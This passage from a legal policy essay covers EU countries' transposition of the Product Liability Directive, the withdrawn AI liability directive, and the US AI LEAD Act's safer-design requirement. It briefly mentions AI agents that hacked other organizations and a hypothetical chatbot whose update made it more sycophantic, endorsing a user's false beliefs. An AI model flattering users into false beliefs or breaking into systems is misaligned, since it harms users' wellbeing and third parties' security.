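Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on October 27, but Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4, according to digitalhandwerk.rocks' *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline might have to rely on older law.

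The rules will also differ somewhat between countries. Finland does not allow the state-of-knowledge defense, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties," which may conflict with the directive's requirement of uniform rules.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault in developing or using AI, including for losses the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger,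 whose maker has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

Neither argument quite fits psychological harm. The new directive already treats a chatbot's maker much like a charger's maker, so the withdrawn proposal would matter less to an injured user than the comparison suggests. But the AI Act gives that user no compensation. The October debate was also partly about AI agents that had hacked other organizations. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses harm during testing, before a product is on the market. The product directive may not cover such harm.

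Consumer groups wanted the EU to reverse the burden of proof completely, while industry groups feared that the presumptions would do so in practice. The industry's fear seems exaggerated for the presumption in complex cases, since the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. Small developers have a better complaint, because they face the same liability as large ones with far less money for testing and lawyers. The Parliament had proposed exempting some small software makers if another company would be liable instead. The final directive only lets small software makers sign contracts in which a business customer agrees not to seek reimbursement from them after paying an injured person.

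### The AI LEAD Act and safer designs

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. That would settle an issue that American plaintiffs now have to argue court by court. But the bill, as introduced, would generally require the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

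American lawyers have argued for decades about requiring claimants to propose a safer design. Defenders of the requirement say a jury needs something to compare the product with; otherwise, a company might have to pay for a danger that no design could remove. Critics say it forces injured people to hire expensive experts to redesign a product they did not make. California's *Barker* rule avoids much of this problem. The EU directive does not require a claimant to propose a safer design, although a court may well find one persuasive.

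The requirement is especially hard to meet for a chatbot, because an outside expert usually cannot retrain the model and measure the result. It is easier to meet if the harm followed an update. The woman in the example could propose the version from before June, which endorsed false beliefs less often in the company's own tests. A user injured by a chatbot that had been sycophantic since launch would have no safer earlier version to propose. Congress could deal with this by requiring the developer to disclose the designs it tested and rejected, or by presuming that a safer design existed if the developer tested none.
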